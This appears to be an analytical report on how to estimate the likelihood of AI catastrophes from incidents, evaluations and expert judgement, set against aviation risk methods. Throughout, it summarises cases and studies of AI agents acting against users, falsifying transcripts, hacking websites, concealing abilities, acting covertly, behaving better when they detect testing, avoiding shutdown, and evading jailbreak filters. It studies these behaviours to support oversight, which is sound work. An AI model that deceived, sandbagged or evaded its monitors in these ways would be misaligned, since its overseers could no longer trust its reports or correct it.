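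Counting more incidents would not solve this problem yet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR report, based on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. None of the 44 became a catastrophe, so the rule of three puts the chance that such an incident becomes one below about 7%. The 700 agents in the July attack were cooperating, so the attack was closer to one trial than to 700, and one trial sets no useful limit. Counting each agent as a separate trial would wrongly lower the limit to 0.4%. The 44 are also only the known cases, and there is no count of the tasks that could have produced one.

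### Misuse that developers report

AI companies publish reports on people who misused their models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts and estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work.

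The causal path is clearer here than in the Hugging Face case, because an attack on a power grid also begins with a break-in. For the espionage campaign to become a catastrophe, the attackers would have had to want destruction instead of information. They would also have had to reach the computers that control physical equipment at many sites and disable that equipment faster than its operators could restore it. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. An analyst could use such cases to estimate how often a break-in leads to a blackout. But the estimate would describe attacks from before capable AI models, and the analyst would still have to guess the attackers' intentions.

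Even this much is missing for biological weapons. A developer that blocks a user who asks about dangerous viruses seldom learns whether the person was a student, a novelist or someone with a laboratory. The request could have led to a catastrophe only if the person had serious intent, obtained materials, made a working agent and released it without being stopped. Developers see the request but not most of the later steps.

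More basically, developers' reports include only the misuse that the company detected and chose to publish. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking how many of a second catch carry marks. A similar method could estimate how much misuse goes undetected. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 40 cases of serious misuse in a year, investigators working from the victims' side find 20, and 8 cases are on both lists. The developer found 8 of the investigators' 20 cases, or 40%, so its 40 cases suggest a total of about 100. The method requires companies and investigators to share their lists, and it assumes that cases missed by one search are no more likely to be missed by the other. Skilled attackers probably evade both, so the true total would be higher, and the missing cases would be those most likely to end in disaster.

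### Incident databases

Public incident databases contain far more events than the other two sources, but most are harms to individuals, such as fraud with a cloned voice or a chatbot's bad advice to someone in distress. Treating their number as a warning of catastrophe would repeat the mistake at Texas City. The useful question about each type of incident is how bad an event the same causal path could produce.

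| Recorded incident | Worst event on the same path | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Many deaths, one at a time | Wider use, with the fault left uncorrected |
| A fraudster clones a voice | Very large financial losses | Fraud spreads faster than banks can tighten their checks |
| An AI agent deletes a company's data | Failure of hospitals or a power supply | The same fault strikes many operators at once, and their backups fail |
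| A model gives wrong instructions to a plant operator | A fatal industrial accident | The operator follows them, and the plant's automatic protection fails |

The conversion chances in the last two rows are the easiest to estimate. Power companies and chemical plants already know how often their backups and automatic shutdowns fail, and the nuclear method of entering an event into a model of the plant would apply with little change. If an AI system gave dangerous instructions in one shift in 1,000, operators followed one in ten of those instructions, and the automatic shutdown failed one time in 1,000, there would be one accident in 10 million shifts. The plant could check the first two figures against its own log within a few years.

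Such a calculation could cover accidents on the scale of LEAP's 50-death event, but it assumes that plants fail independently, and they might not if they all took advice from the same model.

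## Evaluation results as a substitute

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Before releasing a model, a developer can run thousands of these tests and count the failures, without waiting for incidents. The result resembles an aviation rate because it divides failures by a known exposure, which incident databases cannot supply. But the exposure here is the number of tests, and a likelihood has to describe what happens outside testing.

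### Three kinds of evaluation

Suppose the harm is a cyberattack by someone who uses the model as a helper. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

attacks attempted × chance that the safeguards let the attacker through × chance that the attack then succeeds

If the harm comes from the model's own conduct, for example an agent that deletes records to hide a failed task, the product is different:

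tasks × chance that the model tries × chance that it is able to × chance that nobody stops it

Each kind of evaluation informs one of these factors.

| Kind of evaluation | What the testers do | Typical result | Factor it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Set hard tasks, often with the safeguards off | The model solves 55% of a set of hacking tasks | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
| Tendency | Give the model an opportunity to misbehave and watch | The model cheats in 4% of runs | Chance that the model tries |
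| Safeguards | Pose as attackers and try to get past the filters | 4% of the attack prompts get through | Chance that nothing stops the attempt |

None of the three gives the number of attacks or tasks. A high capability score does not make harm likely if hardly anyone tries to cause it, and a bad tendency may do little damage in a model too weak to act on it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about developers' published results, treating a capability score as an input to a risk model and objecting to its use as the output.

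Safeguard results need particular care, because the success rate per prompt can be very different from the rate per attacker. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that Anthropic had built for its Claude model on 10,000 artificial attack prompts. The filters cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. If an attacker could try 50 prompts with an independent 4.4% chance each, the chance that at least one worked would be about 89%. The prompts are not independent, and real attackers succeeded less often. When Anthropic invited the public to try, 339 people took part and four, about 1%, got through all eight levels of the challenge. However, other people could use a successful method if its inventor shared it.

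### When a simulation counts as data

The FAA counts effects that occur in a simulation as empirical data, in the same class as effects on real flights. An airline could put 500 crews in a simulator, fail an engine on take-off and use the share who lose control as evidence about real engine failures. Under that rule, an AI developer's test results would also count as empirical data and would rank above expert opinion.

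They deserve that rank only if the simulation is representative. Its situations must come up about as often as they do in service, or the analyst must know the real frequencies and correct for the difference. The crew must behave as it would in the air, and the simulated aircraft must match the one passengers will fly in. Crews can behave differently in a simulator because they expect trouble. The Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in 2012 was probably more alert than an ordinary crew, so the result was, if anything, too favourable.

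Even accident rates from real flights depend on the mix of cases. In the FAA's 2024 guidance, airports without a control tower had 12.33 accidents per million take-offs and landings over twelve years, and airports with one had 6.94. A statistical test practically rules out chance, but the FAA notes that better pilots may prefer airports with towers, so the tower itself might account for only part of the gap. In an AI evaluation, the testers choose the mix, usually favoring hard or tempting cases because easy ones would teach them little.

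### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI has gone further than most in turning capability scores into likelihoods. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using a six-step method. The model of a ransomware attack on a small company shows how the steps work.

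1. Choose the scenario. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI. The nine range from an amateur's fraudulent emails to sabotage of a large power or water facility. In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small company through a flaw in a public website, copies its files, encrypts the originals and demands money.
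2. Split the risk into factors. These are the number of gangs, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The researchers split the chance of success again, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the steps in cyberattacks. The gang has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply.
3. Estimate each factor without AI. The figures come from security companies' surveys, police and government reports, and case studies, mostly from before criminals made much use of AI.
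4. Choose a measurable indicator for each factor. The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and summarised an AI model by the hardest one it could solve.
5. Ask experts to translate the indicator into the factor. A typical question is how likely the gang would be to break in if it had an AI model able to solve every task up to a given one.
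6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to get a range for the total.

The baseline can be checked by hand. The researchers assumed ten gangs, each making 200 attacks a year. The gang has a 60% chance of breaking in, 50% of running its own programs, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of spreading to other machines and 80% of encrypting the files. Four easier steps, such as finding the files and sending them out, together have a 59% chance. The product is 6.4%, which gives 128 successful attacks a year. Each costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because roughly 30% of victims pay about $550,000. The total is

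10 gangs × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The researchers compared part of this with an outside figure. The ten gangs would collect about $20 million in ransoms between them. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the ransomware trade earned as much per person, ransoms would total $600 million. The research firm Chainalysis estimated worldwide payments in 2024 at $813 million. The comparison suggests that the order of magnitude is right. It can't confirm the separate factors, because half as many attacks with twice the chance of success would give the same total. It also covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the damage.

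The next table shows how the estimates change when the gangs have AI. "Late-2025 AI" means a model that could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The last column assumes a model that solves every task in both benchmarks.

| Factor (most likely value) | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
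| Break in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run their own programs | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four easier steps together | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| All steps multiplied | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |

The gains at each step are small, but they multiply. With late-2025 AI, each attack is about 1.6 times as likely to succeed, and there are about 29% more attacks.

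For late-2025 AI, the middle 90% of yearly damage results from the sixth step's simulation runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. The most likely simulated chance of success is 1.6%, while the most likely values of the steps multiply to 10%. The simulated figure is lower because one hard step is enough to make the whole product small. The most likely yearly damage is $103 million, almost the same as the baseline, but the two cannot be compared directly because the baseline is a single multiplication of best guesses.

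### How far to trust the ransomware figures

The figures with AI in the table came from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Murray and colleagues had play five different experts to cover all nine scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also recruited nine cybersecurity specialists, who each gave 50 estimates over two rounds, but only for the ransomware scenario. In that scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

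Both groups gave some odd answers. One human expert gave a value a third of the baseline, which implied that AI would make attackers less effective, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that a model able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less. In two of the nine scenarios, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that clumsy AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrower ranges they gave compared with the baseline, which cut off the high-damage end.

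SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that treating the parameters as independent is a limiting assumption. Once the AI model's score is fixed, the number of gangs in the calculation does not depend on how often attacks succeed, but a more profitable crime attracts more criminals. If the success rate doubled and the number of gangs doubled in response, the damage would rise fourfold instead of twofold. Companies would also react, for instance by keeping better backups, but the calculation holds their defences constant. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which would be larger.

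Some critics would therefore skip the factors and ask experts directly how much damage a new AI model would cause, since an expert can allow for criminals and defenders reacting to each other. In SaferAI's experience, experts find narrow questions easier, and estimating the factors separately shows where they disagree. But if they agree on every factor and still disagree about the total, the risk model has left out whatever they disagree about. The obvious test would be to run the two methods side by side, which the researchers have not yet done.

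The benchmarks are also a poor match for some factors. The researchers link ransom size to Cybench because it includes encryption puzzles and strong encryption may help in a negotiation, but they admit that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. The scores also go out of date quickly. By the end of 2025, about three months after the cut-off for "late-2025 AI", the best Cybench score had risen from 55% to 82%.

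Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The structure is more useful than the totals, because it shows which steps an attacker finds hardest and where a defender's spending might help most. In the FAA's terms, the baseline is patchy empirical data and the step from a score to a probability is judgement. An earlier paper from the same group, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), explains that many AI risks have no precedent, so the first estimates have to rely on experts. The group hopes that evaluations and experiments comparing people with and without AI help will replace some of that expert judgement.

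### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Capability tests produce plenty of successes and failures to count. Tests of safeguards and tendencies may produce no failures, and the rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. To show that failures would average no more than one a day, the developer would need three million runs without a failure.

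A language model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses 99 times may succeed on the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability that a request would succeed, which they call the elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether it did. An ordinary test would probably record "no failure" both for a request with a probability of 1% and for one with a probability of one in a billion, even though the first is a cause for concern.

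The researchers then looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests grows. Hydrologists do something similar when they estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river records. Write p for the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The method assumes that the score

−ln(−ln p)

rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n, once n is large. This follows from a branch of statistics called extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, under fairly general conditions. The researchers fitted the line to the ten riskiest test requests and extended it.

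Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, or 10 to the power −3, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%, or 10 to the power −2. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −3 to −2. If the line is straight, it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Rarity of the request | Exponent | Chance that it draws out the behaviour | Source |
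|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | −0.59 | 26% | Forecast |

If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 requests once, the test would most likely have shown no failures. But among a million requests, the developer should expect to find one that produces a failure in about a quarter of attempts.

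To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without safeguards write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results in larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request in 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. One band in the FAA's Order 8040.4C spans a factor of ten, so most of these forecasts would have been off by at most about one band.

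Across all the sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests. That difference matters more to a safety manager than the average error, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

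They also tested the method on harmful tendencies. They gave Claude 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the simpler method. However, a model with real tools may act differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

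The largest extrapolation in these tests was about a thousandfold, from hundreds of requests to hundreds of thousands. A popular model handles billions. The researchers expect the line to continue, but checking it at that scale would be too expensive. The method also depends on the ten riskiest requests in the test, and a different sample could give a different slope.

The strongest assumption is that test requests and real requests come from the same source. This assumption fails immediately when attackers study a model and adjust their wording. For ordinary use, a developer can come closer to meeting it by building tests from real conversations. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes taking conversations with earlier models, removing identifying details, and having a new model write its own final reply. The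 sample is still limited to situations that users brought to the older models, and people tend to give a more capable model longer and riskier tasks.

### A cheating rate and what it measures

Most published tendency results use situations that the testers wrote. Suppose a testing company writes 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat on its task, and runs two models through each scenario many times. One model cheats in 8% of its runs and the other in 60%.

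Both figures would come from counting, and the gap between them would be far too large to be due to chance. A company choosing an agent would be right to consider it. If the scenarios matched ordinary work, even the better model would cheat 80,000 times in a million tasks.

But multiplying such rates by the number of tasks in real use would not reliably predict the number of incidents, because the rates are averages over scenarios that the testers selected. The better model's 8% could come from cheating in 40% of runs in five tempting scenarios and never in the other 20. With that same test result, the model would cheat in 0.04% of its work if only one real task in 1,000 offered that kind of temptation, but in 40% if a company used it only for such tasks.

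More runs would not help with this. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and a million more runs of the same 25 scenarios would still give 4%, with no information about a twenty-sixth. For predicting behavior in new scenarios, the sample size is 25. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, even a model that never cheated in any of the 25 could cheat in up to about 11% of scenarios of that type, and that assumes the testers drew the 25 at random from all the possible ones.

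To turn such scores into a rate, someone would have to find out how often each kind of situation occurs in real use and weight the scenarios accordingly. Waymo's researchers did this by weighting human crash rates by the districts where its taxis drive. AI companies have the usage records to attempt the same for ordinary cheating. Calculating a rate for catastrophes would also require an estimate of how often cheating leads to something worse.

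### Models that recognise a test

Pilots know when they are in a simulator, and AI models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. A group of human judges would do so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

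Test results may understate how often a model misbehaves in use if it behaves better when it thinks it is being watched. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user. The share of test runs with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

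If a model recognises 80% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.4% means that it misbehaves in 2% of the tests it mistakes for real use. Its rate in real use would probably be similar, since most real use will look real to it. If it recognises 99% of its tests, the same 0.4% means 40%. Developers can't correct the measured rate without knowing the share of tests that the model recognises, which is hard to estimate if the model doesn't mention that it suspects a test.

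More capable agents can also interfere with the measurement. Failure counts depend on accurate records, and some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained falsified passages.

### Abilities that testers do not find

A capability score is a lower limit on what a model can do, because testers give it a particular set of tools, instructions and attempts, and later users may get better results. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten will usually fail on a single try, but an attacker who can make ten independent tries has a 65% chance of at least one success.

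Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples of the task was often enough. This is encouraging for developers, who can retrain their own models this way, but it also means that a test using prompts alone can seriously understate what a model can do. The method needs good examples, and testers may have none for some of the most dangerous tasks.

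Testers are much more likely to miss an ability a model has than to credit it with one it lacks, though the second error does happen, for instance when the answers were in the model's training data. A risk model that uses capability scores as inputs, as SaferAI's does, will therefore tend to underestimate the chance of a successful attack, even if the experts translate each score perfectly.

### How many people will try

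No test of the model can measure the number of attempts. Lacking a direct measure, SaferAI's researchers linked the number of ransomware gangs to BountyBench, reasoning that a model good at finding software flaws would make it easier to get into ransomware. The simulated experts' 90% range for late-2025 AI was 4 to 58 gangs. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities like this than about the chance of success at each step, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

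Ransomware at least has a baseline, because police and security firms know roughly how many gangs exist. Murray and colleagues point out that the method runs into difficulty when the baseline is zero. Their example is unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. There are no such attackers or attempts in the baseline, so an estimate that AI will double or triple the number still gives zero, and the analyst has to invent an absolute figure. The AI-assisted attacks that worry governments most are of this kind, and their damage is also the hardest to average, since a single very large event could outweigh all the others.

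Uplift studies can supply some of the missing data by measuring the chance that an attempt succeeds directly, instead of inferring it from a benchmark. Researchers give one group an AI model and another group ordinary tools, then compare how many people in each group complete a dangerous task or a harmless substitute for it. But the volunteers try the task because the researchers asked them to, so these studies don't show how many people outside the laboratory would try, or how many of those would keep trying after a first failure. Those are questions for police and intelligence services, which have very few cases to draw on.

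## How AI rules and developers rate likelihood without frequency data

Developers release new frontier models every few months, and regulators want a risk assessment for each of the most capable ones. Nobody has a sound estimate of likelihood to put in these assessments, so developers describe the risk in words, or act on what a model can do without stating the probability of harm.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

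The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess "systemic risks", its term for harms on a very large scale, but doesn't specify how. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the European Commission, set out one way to comply in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

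The Code's safety and security chapter requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. Ziosi and colleagues report that the estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" and can take the form of a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The Code's own examples differ greatly in how informative they are.

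| Form of estimate | Example in the Code | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" | Very little, because one word covers both probability and severity |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" | The two judgements separately, but not how rare "unlikely" is |
| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage" | Both ranges, against later events |

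A developer can therefore meet the duty with a single word, whereas an air traffic panel has to rate severity and likelihood separately.

The Code is stricter about evidence. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's paper, developers' estimates must take account of tests for each risk (such as benchmarks, attacks on the safeguards and uplift studies), modelling of how harm could unfold after release, and monitoring data from models already on the market. The Code leaves developers to work out how to turn this evidence into a probability. Ziosi and colleagues find no specific guidance on how to present an estimate so that it is useful for a decision and still shows the uncertainty.

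The estimate may not determine the decision, because signatories sort models into risk tiers defined by capability, and adding risk estimates is optional. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often omit this margin.

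### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to add protections or stop. Developers using one ask whether a model has reached that level, which testers may be able to answer, instead of how likely a catastrophe is.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that have enough access and skill to sabotage an organisation that relies on them. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

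1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress runs, or looks set to run, at double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

In Anthropic's example of the second case, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

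This is unusually exact, but only about capability. Once a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" about the danger that remains. For the weapons thresholds, the argument has to show that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic does not say how much more likely is significant, and its policy has no numerical scale of likelihood. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

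Similarly, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in an area such as biology if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm and did not base the decision on a probability.

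The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues note that some researchers want a safety case to show that the probability of catastrophe is below an agreed limit. But engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and a well-organised argument about known risks can give false comfort about unknown ones.

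Thresholds mostly postpone the question of likelihood. A developer assumes that a model below the threshold is too weak for a catastrophe to be likely. Once a model crosses it, the developer has to argue that safeguards bring the risk back down and choose a term to describe how far they lower it.

### What "very low" rests on

Anthropic has published more of these verbal ratings than most developers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4.6 model almost the same rating. In April it rated the more capable Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according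 to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

None of these terms has a stated range, so a move from "very low" to "low" might mean that the risk rose by half or a hundredfold. Anthropic rates the risk as a whole, so each term combines likelihood with severity. An airport would be doing the same if it reported the overall rating from its risk matrix but not the likelihood and severity ratings behind it.

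Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does set out the argument behind the word. The subject is misalignment, meaning that something in a model's own processing pushes it towards conduct that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind,

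risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic fills in the factors with verbal ratings, which it supports with a series of claims.

| Claim in the August report | Rating |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
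| Expected harm from severe misalignment limited to particular situations | Low |
| Prevention of catastrophic harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | Likely |
| Prevention of catastrophic harm from unnoticed, widespread misalignment | Somewhat likely |

Four lines of evidence support the third claim: experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of how the current models were trained, and tests of their behavior. Anthropic rates severe, widespread misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

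That step is sound only if the four lines can fail independently, and the first claim in the table casts doubt on this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, points out that Anthropic itself concedes that many of its other claims would fail if models could act covertly. Suppose, for illustration, that severe misalignment would escape each line of evidence one time in five. If the lines are independent, it would escape all four one time in 625. Now add a 10% chance that the models are good at hiding, in which case all four lines miss it:

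0.9 × 1/625 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.101, or about 1 in 10

Covert ability is a shared cause of failure, like the lightning strike that disables both flight control channels. The argument depends mainly on the claim that is hardest to check, since a model with the ability might not show it in a test.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch bad conduct. In 141,006 runs of an evaluation, models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, and they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found these only when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack. This is one of the few cases in the debate where both the number of incidents and the number of runs are known. The rate is about 1 in 47,000 runs, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. It covers only one kind of test, but it could serve as the first half of a precursor calculation.

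By Anthropic's reasoning, the claims support a rating of "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the claims, agrees with the "low" rating.

Outside reviewers have accepted some of developers' risk ratings and questioned the support for others. In February Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. It also admitted that month that showing its models had not reached its threshold for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). In May METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support the rating. According to a security blogger's reading of the next report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), by August Anthropic rated the risk "low", with less confidence, because its models had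 reached the top of its best tests. METR agreed with "low" in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some reviewers had more freedom than others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

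A rating can also be wrong because the developer is mistaken about whether a control is working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company found its filters had not covered these chats for eleven months, and downgraded its February assessment of itself. The FAA would not have counted a control that was partly switched off, and wording the rating more carefully would not have revealed the gap.

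The ratings are also hard to combine. If "low" meant a 1 in 100 yearly chance for each of four separate threats, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 1 in 25. Anthropic's policy calls for an overall assessment as well as one for each threat, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly leave out criteria for combining risks.

### One hazard, three verdicts

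This example uses invented numbers to show how much a rating can depend on its source. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help attackers shut down power grids in several countries for weeks, and that such an event would kill 100,000 people. The developer estimates the likelihood from each of the three substitutes and places the results on the Air Traffic Organization's calendar scale, whose lowest band covers events expected less than once in 30 years.

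| Substitute | How the developer gets the estimate | Per year | Band | Verdict for a catastrophic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller incidents | 10 break-ins at power companies a year × 1 in 100,000 that one becomes a catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | Extremely Improbable | Medium: may go ahead |
| Evaluation results | 1 attempt a year × 10% that it gets past the safeguards × 1% that it succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | Extremely Improbable | Medium: may go ahead |
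| Expert judgement | Median answer of a panel | 1 in 20 | Extremely Remote | High: barred |

The model, hazard and matrix are the same in every row, but whether the release is allowed depends on which row the developer uses. Averaging the three estimates does not help much. The median is 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean is about 1 in 585 and the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 59. All three fall in the lowest band, so the release goes ahead, but if that band began at once in 100 years instead, only the arithmetic mean would bar it.

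Someone therefore has to choose both the source of the likelihood ratings and the bands. In aviation, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas each AI company currently sets its own criteria. Touzet and colleagues suggest a system closer to aviation's, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with limits set in advance.

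The scale is also poorly suited to a harm this large. For an event that kills 100,000 people, the three estimates imply averages of 10, 100 and 5,000 deaths a year, compared with about 400 deaths on board airliners in 2025. Depending on the source, the average ranges from far below the airliner figure to more than ten times as high.

The three rows can disagree without two of them being wrong. The incident row covers only attacks that resemble past break-ins. The evaluation row depends on the guess of one attempt a year, and with 50 attempts it would agree with the experts. The expert panel may have been thinking of routes that neither calculation includes, or may simply have been alarmed. Under one FAA rule, the disagreement would not matter if a single flaw in the model's safeguards were enough to cause the event, because the risk would then count as high in every row.

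### Report a range

The developer could report only a range, 0.01% to 5% a year. The Code's quantitative example allows this, and a range is more honest than a point estimate in the middle. The range also shows what is worth finding out, because better information could change the decision when a range crosses the line between "may go ahead" and "barred".

But a regulator still has to make one decision, so it needs a rule for which end of the range to use. As with Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, the choice is between barring nearly every new kind of model and barring almost none. The range is also an estimate, and is often too narrow. Ranges are a better way to report likelihood, but a regulator needs one of the other responses to turn a range into a decision.

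### Forbid low ratings that rest on judgement

The FAA does not accept its lowest likelihood rating on judgement alone, and AI regulators could adopt a similar rule. Anthropic came close to applying one to itself in August, when it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty. A formal rule would have blocked the "very low" rating that the company gave automated research in February. METR found that rating unsupported three months later.

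It is hard to decide where to set the floor, and whoever sets it in effect decides whether every model whose rating rests on judgement can be released. In the example, a floor of 1 in 100 a year would change nothing, because 1 in 100 is still in the lowest band. A floor of 1 in 20 would bar the release of that model and all the others, including some that are probably harmless.

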